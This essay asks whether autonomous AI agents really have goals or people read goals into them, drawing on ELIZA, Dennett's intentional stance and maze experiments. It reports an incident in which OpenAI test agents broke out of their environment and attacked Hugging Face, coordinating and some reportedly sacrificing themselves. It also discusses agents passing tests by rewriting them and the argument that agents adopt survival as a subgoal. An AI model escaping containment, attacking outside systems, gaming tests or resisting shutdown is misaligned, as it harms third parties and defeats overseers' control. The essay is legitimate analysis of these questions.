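# Do autonomous AI agents have goals, or do people read goals into them?

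## What the ELIZA charge says and what agents changed

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a computer program with understanding, feeling or intention because its output resembles human talk. It is named after ELIZA, a 1960s program that played a psychotherapist. For decades the question was whether people who felt understood by a machine in conversation were fooling themselves. Since 2024 companies have also been running language models, the programs behind chatbots, as agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out, the model reads the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops or someone stops it. Agents repair software, search the web and send messages for hours with nobody watching, and people describing this work quickly use words such as "tried", "wanted" and "gave up".

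Researchers disagree about what people are describing when they say an agent has goals. Some hold that agents have goals that can be observed. Others say the goals belong to the people who build and instruct the agents, and a third group holds that agents lack something any real goal requires. All three groups have to answer the ELIZA charge, the objection that people who see goals in an agent are repeating the mistake of ELIZA's users, who read understanding into a simple chatbot.

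### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, explained the program in *ELIZA* (1966) in enough detail for a reader to rebuild it. The user typed a sentence, and the program scanned it from left to right for keywords, keeping the one with the highest rank. Each keyword had a list of templates that cut the sentence into parts, and each template had a list of stock replies with a slot for one of the parts. Given "You are very helpful", the program swapped "you" for "I", matched the words "I are" followed by anything, and printed "What makes you think I am very helpful". The next time the template matched, the program used the next reply on the list. Weizenbaum compared this with a foreigner who understands only the words "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and politely asks how long his companion has been very unhappy these days.

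When a sentence had no keyword, ELIZA replied with a filler such as "Please go on", or sometimes with a line it had made earlier from a sentence containing "my" and stored. In Weizenbaum's published dialogue, a woman's last word is "Bullies", and the program asks whether that has to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there. The question came from a stack of stored lines, though it reads like an analyst returning to a theme.

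Weizenbaum deliberately had ELIZA play a therapist. If a patient mentions a boat trip and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum called the knowledge and insight that the patient credits to the therapist "the speaker's contribution to the conversation".

Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (Weizenbaum, 1967) added a story that is now widely repeated. His secretary, who had watched him write the program and knew it was a machine, asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and asked, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" By 1976 he was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people", in a passage that Eliza Archaeology's *Weizenbaum's Secretary*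 (2024) quotes.

This is thin evidence. Weizenbaum didn't say how many subjects were hard to convince, and people can want privacy while knowing that nobody is there, as they do when they write in a diary. Eliza Archaeology, a research project on the program's history, also found several versions of the famous dialogue and signs that someone had tidied it before publication.

### The charge as an argument

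The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later defined the ELIZA effect as reading "far more understanding than is warranted" into strings of symbols put together by a computer. In his simplest example, extracted in *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers Review* (Harkness, 2017), a customer thinks a cash machine is grateful because its screen shows "THANK YOU". In *LLMorphism*, Capraro (2026) suggests that the habit comes from a rule of thumb that used to be sound. For most of history only people produced open-ended, meaningful language, so it made sense to treat fluent language as the sign of a mind, and people now apply this rule where it no longer holds. Capraro presents this explanation as plausible but does not test it.

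The argument runs as follows. Fluent, responsive language triggers belief in a mind. It does so even where there is no mind, as with ELIZA. The belief would therefore have arisen either way, and so it is no evidence. In the notation of probability, with "goal" in place of "mind":

odds of a goal after the impression = odds before × P(impression | goal) ÷ P(impression | no goal)

If people get the impression that an agent has a goal about as often when it has none as when it has one, that impression barely changes the odds that it has one.

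The ELIZA charge discounts observers' impressions as evidence of a mind or a goal, but it cannot show that either is absent. We know ELIZA had neither because Weizenbaum wrote its rules and could list them. A language model's rules for picking its next words came from training, which adjusted billions of numbers until the output fitted examples and earned rewards, and nobody can read those rules the way one can read ELIZA's script. A critic who brings the charge against a language model can reuse the 1966 point about observers, but needs separate evidence that the model has no mind or goals.

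An impression of agency that lasts through long use does not settle whether a system has goals either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) discusses the philosophers Cappelen and Dever's view that this impression fades quickly with ELIZA but persists with current models. The paper answers that better performance could simply make the ELIZA effect stronger.

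People read goals into movement as well as words, which counts against the reply that an agent's deeds are harder to misread than its words. Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They asked 34 women simply to write down what happened. One described it almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she called the large triangle "he" near the end. The other 33 wrote about living beings, mostly people (two saw birds), and 19 of them told a connected story, typically about two men and a girl.

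Of the film's 34 viewers, 33 had the impression of a goal, though none of the figures had one. Even if every viewer saw a goal wherever one existed, the fraction in the formula could not exceed 34/33, or about 1.03, so the impression is almost no evidence of a goal. This limit applies only to this film, which its makers designed to be read as a drama.

The film constrained what viewers read into it, however. In a second group of 36, told to treat the figures as persons, 35 called the large triangle aggressive or something close to it, and half explained the fight as two men fighting over a woman. Heider and Simmel traced such agreement to features of the motion. Sudden impacts looked like blows, and figures that entered and left together seemed to belong together. When a third group saw the film backwards, 42 of 44 still saw human actions, but their stories diverged. So people project in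 response to real structure in behaviour. In this case Heider and Simmel had created that structure themselves, by cutting the figures out of cardboard and moving them a little between exposures. Viewers of a film also cannot wedge the door shut to see what the small triangle does instead, a limit that matters for any comparison with agents.

The charge returned in September 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had retold the episode as a history featuring "brave comrades". Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI* collected the objections. The neuroscientist Anil Seth said that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". The economist Christian Catalini said the agents were solving the kind of problem developers had trained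 them on. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found it "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without such language. Hofstadter had the same difficulty describing programs that drew analogies, and asked how else one would put it. A phrase can be hard to avoid and still be false, and whether Seth's comparison fits depends on how agents work.

### One run of an agent

In an invented example, an online shop's software includes a test, which is a small program that checks another program. This one checks that a ten per cent discount code reduces a 100-euro order to 90 euros. The test fails. A programmer types an instruction to find the cause, fix it and leave the test unchanged, then goes to lunch.

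1. The scaffold, the ordinary software around the model, assembles one long text: the standing instructions of the company that sells the product, the programmer's request, and a description of the tools, which can open a file, edit a file or run a command. It sends this text to the model.
2. The model returns more text. Some of it is chain of thought, the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer or action; here it amounts to a plan to reproduce the failure first. The rest is a tool call, a line in a fixed format that names the command to run.
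3. The scaffold runs the command and adds the result to the text. The computer lacks the program that runs tests.
4. The scaffold sends the longer text back. The model's next output is a call to install the missing program. Now the test runs, and the result reads 100 where it should read 90.
5. The model calls for the pricing file and then changes how the discount function rounds. The test still gives 100. The next output undoes that change and searches the code for every place that sets the total. The search turns up an invoice function that recalculates the total from list prices and so wipes out the discount.
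6. An edit there makes the test pass. The model then calls for all the shop's other tests, which nobody had requested, and they pass too.
7. The model returns a short report without a tool call. The scaffold treats that as the end and stops the loop. A limit on time or on the amount of text would have stopped it otherwise.

The user specified the outcome and one prohibition. An objective that people state in the instructions is an assigned goal. The scaffold provided the tools and kept the model running. A model by itself takes in a text, produces more text and then stops, so without the scaffold there would have been no second attempt. But the scaffold contains nothing about discounts and would have worked equally well for planning a holiday.

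The model chose the steps: the installation, the wrong guess about rounding, and the wider search. Nobody had asked it to install the missing program. Doing so was a derived goal, an unstated objective that an agent adopts as a means to another. Earlier training supplied the knowledge of code behind those choices, and habits as well. Running the other tests at the end looks like a trained disposition, a tendency left by training that appears even when the instructions do not ask for it. It could also count as a derived goal, if a proper repair includes breaking nothing else. The question cannot be settled from a single run; one would have to vary the instruction and see whether the habit persists.

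Some dispositions are less welcome. An agent can make a test pass by rewriting it, which is why the programmer forbade changes to the test. Reviewers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, look for such "reward hacks" in the runs behind its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

The agent differs from ELIZA in two ways. First, its wider search depended on a failure two steps back, whereas each ELIZA reply in the published dialogue, apart from those that used stored lines, answered only the sentence just before it. Weizenbaum wrote that any other continuity was the reader's illusion. The second difference is in the evidence. ELIZA's success lay in how its replies struck the person at the keyboard, but the discount test passes or fails even if nobody reads the output. An observer did not imagine the repair, though they can still misdescribe what produced it.

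### How long agents work unattended

The usual measure of agents is METR's time horizon, which people often misread. METR times skilled professionals on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has an agent try the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

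METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report in The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Those figures are second-hand. METR's earlier set of tasks could not support them, since METR called its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but the update added longer tasks.

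METR says that completing a task that takes a person a working week does not mean an agent can run alone for a week, and notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent working at four times human speed would finish a forty-hour task in ten hours. The tasks in the earlier set were also tidy and had automatic scoring, which most work lacks. The models did badly when the update tested judgment, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons in real work.

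The length of a run matters to the question of goals because longer runs leave room for obstacles. METR describes a task of several hours as work on a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. Such a run contains many points like step 5, where the first method fails and something has to change. But a success rate does not show what makes the steps coherent.

### Three senses of having a goal

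Suppose the programmer comes back from lunch and says the agent wanted the test to pass. If someone asked whether she meant that literally, she could answer in three ways.

She might mean an as-if goal, which people ascribe to a system because it helps them predict what the system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett uses the term "intentional stance" for predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Freire and colleagues give his example of a chess program that "wants" to protect its queen, and stress that taking the stance requires no assumption about the program's real nature. In this sense the remark is true if it leads to good predictions, for instance that the agent will run the test again after each edit, and the same kind of remark could be true of the large triangle.

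A functional goal is a state or disposition of the system that steers its behaviour towards an outcome and changes the means when circumstances change. A system can fit an "as-if" description without having a functional goal, although Freire and colleagues group the two as "functional or 'as-if'" descriptions. For example, a recording of every command the agent issued, played back on a fresh copy of the shop's software, would make the same repair, and anyone who had seen only that run could describe the agent and the recording in the same words. If the invoice function were moved to another file, the recording would edit the wrong place and carry on, while a system with the functional goal would search again. Saying that an agent "literally" has a goal is, in this sense, a claim about what causes its behaviour, and an experiment can refute it.

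Seth's water runs around a stone, but it does not climb out of a hollow to reach lower ground on the far side. An agent that undoes a failed edit and starts elsewhere is doing something closer to climbing out. The run is invented, so it proves nothing about actual agents and only indicates what to look for.

The last possibility is a goal in the full sense, an outcome that matters to the system itself, as food matters to an animal that will weaken and die without it. If the discount test keeps failing, customers pay too much and the programmer is frustrated, but the agent has nothing obvious at stake. Taken literally in this sense, the remark means that the agent does have a stake, and a cleverer search through the code would not by itself establish that.

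All three senses of "goal" are distinct from consciousness. Freire and colleagues separate agency, which covers planning and self-control, from experience, which covers pain, pleasure and feeling, and note that ascribing agency to a system does not imply that it has experience. Having as-if or functional goals therefore doesn't settle whether a system experiences anything. The full sense is more closely tied to experience, because one can hold that nothing matters to a thing that feels nothing. But one can also hold that things matter to an organism because it has to stay alive, in which case a bacterium swimming towards sugar has a stake in reaching it whether or not it feels anything. A person can also be conscious without having a goal, for example while lying in the grass and enjoying the sun.

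Where a goal came from is a separate question, though people arguing about agents often mix it with the others. In an essay summarised by The Indian Express, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the agents in recent incidents were still trying to complete tasks that people had set, and that there is little evidence so far that agents have persistent goals of their own. An assigned goal can still be a functional one, and "trying to complete" a task already suggests that it is.

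The ELIZA charge challenges any inference to a functional or full goal from how an agent's behaviour looks. It does not challenge the as-if sense, which already allows that the goal may exist only in the description. The remaining question is which of the three senses the behaviour of actual agents supports, based on evidence that does not depend on the impression they make.

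## The case that agents' goals are observed

People who hold that agents really have goals can base their case on predictions of what agents will do, rather than on the impression agents make. A prediction can fail even when the impression behind it is strong, so a long record of correct predictions is a kind of evidence ELIZA's users never had. The argument goes back to Daniel Dennett's work on the intentional stance, which he began half a century before anyone ran a language model as an agent.

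### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined a person trying to predict the next move of a computer she is playing at chess. She could take the physical stance and trace the energy through the machine, which would work in principle but be hopelessly laborious. She could take the design stance and follow the program's instructions, assuming that nothing breaks, but the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. Her best hope is to take the intentional stance and ask which move would be most rational for a player that aims at checkmate and has information about the board.

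In *True Believers*, later a chapter of *The Intentional Stance*, Dennett (1981) turned this into a method of prediction. The person using it treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. When the computer turns out to lack the program for running tests, she would expect the agent repairing the shop's discount code to get that program, though she couldn't say which command it would use. Dennett regarded this vagueness as a strength. Nobody can predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but one can often predict which side he will take without knowing anything about his brain.

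Dennett wrote that any system whose behaviour the recipe predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He considered the objection that one could describe a lectern as a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and always be right in predicting that it will not move. He answered that we already knew the lectern would stay put, and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. For a system to count as a believer, the recipe has to give us predictions that we did not have before.

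That answer seems to make goals depend on how clever the observer is. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised this objection by imagining Martians who can calculate the path of every particle on Wall Street and so never need to mention what a broker wants. Dennett replied that these Martians would still miss a fact about the world. They could predict each movement of a broker's fingers as he telephones an order for 500 General Motors shares, but they would not see that he could have moved his fingers differently, or someone else could have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. Dennett held that people can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but that whether it works is an objective matter.

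Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used information theory to argue that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a list of every data point, whether or not anyone has found that description. For example, a picture might consist of 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, each dot black or white. Listing the dots one by one takes 900 bits, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the picture shows black bars on white, with nine dots out of place, one can instead send the rule "ten black, ten white, and so on" for each row and then list the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out one dot among 900, so the nine exceptions take about 90 bits and the rule adds little.

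He also argued that a person who uses a real pattern to bet on the next dot will beat chance over time, even if the pattern is noisy. By contrast, he observed that nobody has ever got rich by betting on the patterns of astrology.

If two players competed to predict ELIZA's replies, one might treat the program as a therapist who wants to understand the patient, and bet that it will ask about whatever troubles her most. The other, who has a copy of the script, would look up the keyword with the highest rank and never lose. Nobody has such a script for a current agent, so a player who assumes that the agent is trying to complete its task has a real chance of winning.

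### Different routes to the same outcome

According to the functional argument, a system has a goal if it reaches the same outcome by different routes, works around obstacles, and stops once it has reached the outcome. Dennett gave an early example in arguing against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to describe animal behaviour purely as responses to stimuli. Suppose a mouse has learned to get food by taking four steps forward and pressing a bar with its nose. If it had learned only those movements, it would jab its nose into empty air when someone moved the bar an inch further away, but Dennett expected it to take a fifth step.

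ELIZA showed no sign of pursuing a goal, because no outcome affected which reply came next. A user who typed that she was bored and about to leave would have got the next reply on the list for that keyword, just as a fascinated user would, so the program was not trying to keep the conversation going. It could not detect that a reply had failed and try a different one, and no result would have made it stop.

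Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, sharpened the argument with what he called the unity condition. A sea animal might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it picks up a certain chemical in the water. A single rule linking a stimulus to a movement covers all of this behaviour, and saying that the animal wants food adds nothing. Another animal might get food in many ways, prompted by many sights and smells. Its movements have nothing in common as movements, and neither do the stimuli. But in every case the animal could do something to get food, or was in a situation closely resembling one where it could, and it did something of that sort. Bennett held that only the second kind of behaviour justifies talk of what an animal wants.

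The agent's actions in the discount repair ranged from installing a missing program to searching the code. They have little in common except that each makes sense as a step towards a working discount.

The unity condition also helps to settle which goal a system has. Bennett asked whether a monkey that gives an alarm call wants its companions to believe that a leopard is near, or only wants them to climb a tree. An observer can tell only from cases in which the two goals would lead the monkey to act differently. Coding agents raise the same problem. An agent may be aiming to calculate a discount correctly or merely to pass a test. An honest repair achieves both, but the two goals can lead to different actions when the agent has the chance to rewrite the test. An agent that rewrites it does not necessarily fail the functional test for goals, since it may have a goal other than the one the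 programmer intended.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a controlled test of an agent built on GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The agent received a text map of a grid and moved one square at a time towards a goal square. In one set of 100 runs, it had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal every time. The researchers also rotated or mirrored a range of other grids, or swapped the start with the goal. A fixed list of moves would no longer have worked, but the agent did about as well as before, with no statistically significant difference on any measure.

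When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the agent still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wasteful moves were towards it. The instructions had explained what keys were for, which may have distracted the agent. The goal square therefore explains most of what the agent did in these small mazes, but not all of it. Reaching the goal also ended the run, so the experiment could not show whether the agent would have stopped by itself.

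An agent's failure is harder to interpret than its success because, as Arghal and colleagues point out, an agent that never reaches a goal may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it. For this reason, the team gave its agent the whole map. When agents could see only part of a grid, even leading models kept returning to squares they had already visited. Some researchers now compute scores of goal-directedness that account for ability.

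### Goedecke's argument from the Hugging Face attack

The agents that people argue about do far more than navigate mazes. In 2026, the blogger Sean Goedecke applied the argument from prediction to the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*. Dwarkesh Patel's essay had by then revived the quarrel over describing AI in human terms. Goedecke compared treating such agents as broadly human-like with treating them as "stochastic parrots", a critics' phrase for programs that string words together by probability without understanding them.

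He accepts that it fits the facts to say either that the agents decided to work together towards their goals or that training had conditioned algorithms to take those actions. But during the attack, he writes, some agents could be persuaded that they should sacrifice themselves for the group, some planned while others carried out the plans, and some argued or refused to cooperate. Someone who thinks of agents as roughly human-like can already explain all of this, but someone who thinks of them as ordinary programs needs a new theory of why they imitate each part of the cooperation.

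Goedecke supports this with two examples. He thinks the chess program Stockfish does not think, but that saying it is trying to protect its king explains a move better than saying it is multiplying numbers. People also find it useful to say that Amazon wants one thing and fears another, even if no one at Amazon has those feelings.

By Dennett's betting standard, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Goedecke is mostly explaining events that had already happened and decides for his opponents what they would have predicted. He does say that the human-like view had arguably predicted by 2009 that agents would coordinate and sacrifice themselves, while people on the parrot side were still mocking the idea of working agents in April 2025. He grants in a footnote that this comparison is partly unfair, because someone can be wrong about what agents can do without being wrong about how human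 they are.

A sceptic can also reply that a program trained on human writing will produce human-looking cooperation. Goedecke answers that such a sceptic already agrees with him without knowing it. That is fair if the only question is how to predict agents. It is weaker support for the claim that they have goals, because a model could copy the way people in stories sacrifice themselves for their comrades without the sacrifice serving any outcome. His own chess example separates having goals from resembling people, since Stockfish is nothing like a person but its moves serve checkmate very consistently.

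### Philosophers who defend beliefs and desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *AI Wellbeing* that language agents have beliefs and desires according to two established theories. Dispositionalists hold that a being has beliefs and desires if it has the dispositions of something that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires. Interpretationists, such as Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a being has them if its behaviour makes sense as rational given those beliefs and desires. On both theories, it also matters how the system would act in other circumstances.

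Their example comes from a 2023 simulation by Park and colleagues in which language agents played characters. One character's initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agents also had a process for considering their goals when deciding whether a new observation deserved attention. A goal could therefore affect what a character attended to as well as what it said about itself. People assigned the party goal, but that concerns only where the goal came from.

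Other theories require inner representations, which are states that stand for things in the world. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) cite research on the insides of language models to argue that the models meet key conditions of several of these theories. They rightly treat dispositions to act separately, since a model could represent the layout of a maze without being disposed to leave the maze.

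In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Lederman and Mahowald approach the question of goals through language. They first defend a version of the view that a model is like a library, which passes on what people have written and has no desires. On this version, even a model's new sentences get their meaning from human text. They then argue that the view has trouble with cases where a model seems to refer to something new, which a librarian can do easily because librarians have beliefs and intentions. Arghal and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Lederman and Goldstein on the question of when it is right to ascribe goals to AI agents.

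These arguments are only as strong as the theories they rely on. A reader who thinks that wanting requires feeling will reject dispositionalism, whatever experiments on agents show.

### Survival as a derived goal

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate often called the godfather of AI, expects able agents to adopt survival as a goal. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* asked him in 2026 whether Anthropic's model Claude has a survival instinct. He replied that a sufficiently intelligent agent can create subgoals to reach the goal people give it. Such an agent, he argued, will realise that it cannot reach that goal unless it survives, so it will make survival a subgoal even if nobody tells it to.

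Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the same author that this was a very old argument and that it rested on a mistake about intelligence. If you ask someone for a cup of coffee, she said, they don't start accumulating all the resources in the world and making sure nobody can stop them. Mitchell added that nobody imagines Sora, a program that generates videos, worrying about being shut off before it finishes one. She thinks people imagine this of chatbots because chatbots use language, which is the same charge made about ELIZA.

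Mitchell's coffee example counts against the extreme version of the argument, in which any goal leads to an unlimited struggle for power, but it counts less against a modest version. A person fetching coffee looks before she crosses the road, and if the nearest café is closed she tries another. She does not push people out of the queue, because she cares about things besides the coffee. Whether an agent's derived goals are limited in a similar way depends on its training and instructions, and neither Hinton's reasoning nor Mitchell's example shows whether they are. The comparison with Sora is less helpful, since a program that only turns requests into videos has no tools for resisting a shutdown.

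Hinton's argument also has a gap that Mitchell did not mention. Suppose the shop's computer will restart at two o'clock, before the agent has finished the repair. The goal of a working discount gives the agent a reason to save its notes so that a new run can continue the repair, but no reason to block the restart unless nothing else could finish the job. For most tasks, it doesn't matter which run finishes them. Researchers who tie goals to living bodies raise a deeper objection, that survival cannot be a subgoal at all.

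The argument also assumes that an agent pursues its assigned goal, so it cannot be evidence that agents do so. Observations of derived goals could provide that evidence. If an agent saved its notes when a restart threatened the repair, but not when the repair was already complete, it would be adjusting its means to an outcome, as the functional test requires.

### The thermostat

A thermostat set to 20 degrees passes a weak version of that test. It brings the room to 20 degrees from 12 or 17, switches the boiler back on after someone opens a window, and switches it off when the room is warm. If passing this version is enough to have a goal, agents have goals, but so do many household appliances.

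Dennett counted the thermostat as the most rudimentary case worth considering. He denied that there was any "magic moment" at which a machine passes from simple switching to really representing the world, but he thought the differences of degree were enormous. The same device attached to a water tank will regulate the water level, because nothing in it is specifically about heat. It could be given an eye that can recognise shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to choose a fuel and buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, it becomes harder to use the device for anything except heating rooms, and it makes more sense to say that its states are about the temperature of the particular room it is in.

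The thermostat does the same thing whether someone has connected it to a room or a tank. A language model can also move from one job to another, but its actions change with the job. A coding agent moved to another shop's software would read different files and make different changes.

Bennett thought Dennett had conceded too much. The thermostat fails the unity condition because everything it does follows one rule, which is to close the switch when the temperature is too low. If the boiler breaks down, the thermostat keeps the switch closed. Bennett agreed that goal talk can be more or less justified, but added that for some things it is not justified at all. On his view, a system passes the functional test only if it has several means of reaching a steady result and no simple trigger explains when it uses each one.

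A sceptic might answer that a single rule also covers a language model, which is that it produces whatever text its training favours. This describes an agent in roughly the way that chemistry describes an animal. The rule applies equally to the repair of the discount, a sonnet and a wrong answer in arithmetic, so it doesn't show what the steps of the repair have in common. Bennett's condition rules out goal talk when a simpler rule picks out the same behaviour, but this rule is too general to pick out the repair.

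### Prediction and as-if goals

Even if describing agents as having goals predicts their behavior better than any other description, this may show only that it is useful to treat them as if they had goals. Goedecke accepts this limit. He says that companies have no thoughts or goals, and that we can treat agents as human-like without claiming anything about their inner states. In a footnote, he calls this approach Dennett's intentional stance.

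In 1971 Dennett wrote that his definition did not say that chess computers really have beliefs and desires, only that one can explain and predict their behaviour by ascribing them. He compared such explanations to a loan. Saying that the computer wants to save its queen takes its intelligence for granted, and someone has to repay the loan later by showing how the machinery produces the move. By 1981 he was arguing that to be a true believer is just to be something whose behaviour one can reliably predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. On this later view, and on the theories that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini examine, an agent that meets the standard really has beliefs and desires.

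The test of whether a system has a goal is whether the goal predicts what the system will do after someone changes its circumstances. A goal that fits one finished run would fit a recording of that run just as well. GPT-OSS-20B coped with locked doors and rotated maps in its mazes, which is evidence that it had a functional goal, at least if a disposition is enough to count as one.

But dispositions can leave an agent's exact goal unsettled. Dennett imagined two observers who ascribe different beliefs and desires to the same woman, predict her equally well for years, and still disagree about a crucial decision. He held that there might be no further fact about which observer had described her real desires, because both patterns could be equally real. Similarly, one observer might say that an agent aims to complete its tasks, and another that it aims to produce whatever its user will approve.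 If neither ever predicted the agent better than the other, Dennett would not look for a further fact to decide between them. He called his position a mild realism, but left others to decide whether it counted as realism.

Some people find evidence from behaviour unsatisfying and want to know what happens inside the system. Dennett thought the pattern in human behaviour was beyond doubt, but he warned against confusing it with a matching structure in the brain, for which he thought the evidence was weaker. Arghal and colleagues looked for such a structure in their maze-running model. They trained separate programs to read its internal activity and recovered a rough map of the grid, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The agent's moves were broadly consistent with the recovered map and plans, whereas ELIZA had no such map to recover.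 But a network can contain information it doesn't use, and a map of a small maze is much easier to look for than whatever keeps an agent on one task for hours.

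## The case that the goals belong to the people who build and prompt agents

Many people who reject talk of "rogue" AI accept that agents pursue objectives. After the attack on Hugging Face, Oliver Buckley, a professor of cyber security at Loughborough University, said in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that the agent had "treated the internet as just another obstacle to overcome in pursuit of its goal", but denied that it had gone rogue in the science-fiction sense. Scientific American reported that the agent had pursued its objective far beyond what researchers intended. It also quoted the security expert Alan Woodward, who asked himself whether the agent had really run amok and answered "No".

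Brookings' *The HAL dilemma*, named after the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, says the danger is "AI doing exactly what we ask, at scale and without mercy". One of its examples is YouTube's recommendation system, which kept people watching by promoting controversy and misinformation. In *The 'War Games' problem*, Deven Desai of the Georgia Institute of Technology uses the film *WarGames* (1983) to illustrate the problem, long known to computer scientists, of giving an agent a goal without controlling what it can and can't do. In the film, a teenager dials into a military computer, thinking it belongs to a games company, and starts a simulated nuclear war. The computer keeps trying to win after he hangs up, and eventually hunts for real launch codes.

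On this view, people give the agent a goal, and the agent pursues it by getting around obstacles that they forgot to make impassable. Behaving this way is enough for the agent to have a functional goal. These writers can accept that and still deny that the goal is the agent's own, so the remaining dispute is about whose goal it is.

Other sceptics seem to concede less. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate Over AI* quotes a post in which the economist Christian Catalini wrote that the model "did not want to escape" and that the agents did not want to sacrifice themselves. He also said that the agents were solving a problem. The two remarks are compatible, because an agent that broke out of its test environment only to solve the problem would not have wanted escape for its own sake.

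Sceptics usually offer three reasons at once: people supplied the objective, the agent is only a mechanism, and it does nothing until someone instructs it. These reasons need separate answers, because the first two also apply to a guard dog. Its owner trained it to guard and its brain is a physical mechanism, yet few people would conclude that only the owner wants a burglar gone. The third reason doesn't apply, since the dog attacks a burglar without waiting for an instruction.

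Sceptics also worry about how talk of goals affects its audience. Catalini thinks it directs attention to the wrong problem. In comments that her university, VUB in Brussels, published in translation, the mathematician Ann Dooms said that OpenAI had encouraged such talk by reporting the attack as though the models were the main actors. That description could still be accurate even if it suits the company, and who is to blame is a question for the law of responsibility.

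### Where the objective came from

An agent's objective may come from the user who typed it, the company that built the scaffold and wrote the standing instructions, or training that rewarded certain results. According to the origin argument, the goal therefore belongs to the people who gave it to the agent.

Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at the University of Cambridge, applied this argument to the Hugging Face attack in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. OpenAI was testing its models on 898 hacking puzzles, each with hidden text that a model could reach only by exploiting a bug. No model had ever solved 198 of these puzzles, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from that group. Salvaggio adds that OpenAI had switched off the safety mechanisms and left the models a way out, through a program that fetched software from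 the internet for them. He thinks a company that trains a model to find exploits should expect it to find some. In the remark that Axios printed, Catalini said the agents were "solving the problem we repeatedly benchmaxxed them on". Benchmaxxing is slang for training a model to score well on tests.

This evidence helps explain what caused the attack, and anyone who wanted to prevent another would start with it. But where a goal came from is a different question from who has it now. A bookkeeper whose employer tells her to reduce late payments takes on that goal, and she will phone a customer who ignores her letters. A squirrel never decided to store food for the winter. Evolution gave it that tendency, but the squirrel itself digs a second hole when the first is full of stones.

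Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* that human purposes are as derived as a robot's. He imagined someone who wants to see the twenty-fifth century and hibernates until then inside a robot built to protect him. Its designers cannot foresee four hundred years of dangers, so the robot has to find its own energy and set its own priorities. Richard Dawkins had described animals as survival machines for their genes. If every goal the robot has is really the sleeper's, then by the same reasoning a person's goals are really those of her genes. Someone who finds that absurd has a reason to give up the principle that goals belong to whatever produced them.

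Catalini's own explanation has the same problem. He told readers to follow the money, writing that researchers at AI companies are in a race and that anything that gets in the way of better models, including security, works against their employers' strongest incentive. If agents' goals aren't their own because researchers instilled them, then by the same reasoning the goals of researchers at OpenAI aren't their own either, because the race instilled them. Catalini presumably doesn't believe that. To attribute the agents' goals to the researchers, he needs to explain why people can adopt a goal from elsewhere as their own but agents can't.

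People can also cause a goal that they don't share. A man who slips his dog food at dinner will soon have a dog that begs. He caused the begging, and his guests may fairly blame him for it, but he doesn't share the dog's goal of getting food from the table. Salvaggio himself writes that nobody sat down at a computer and told the agents to hack Hugging Face. If the break-in was a goal at all, it is hard to name anyone at OpenAI who had it.

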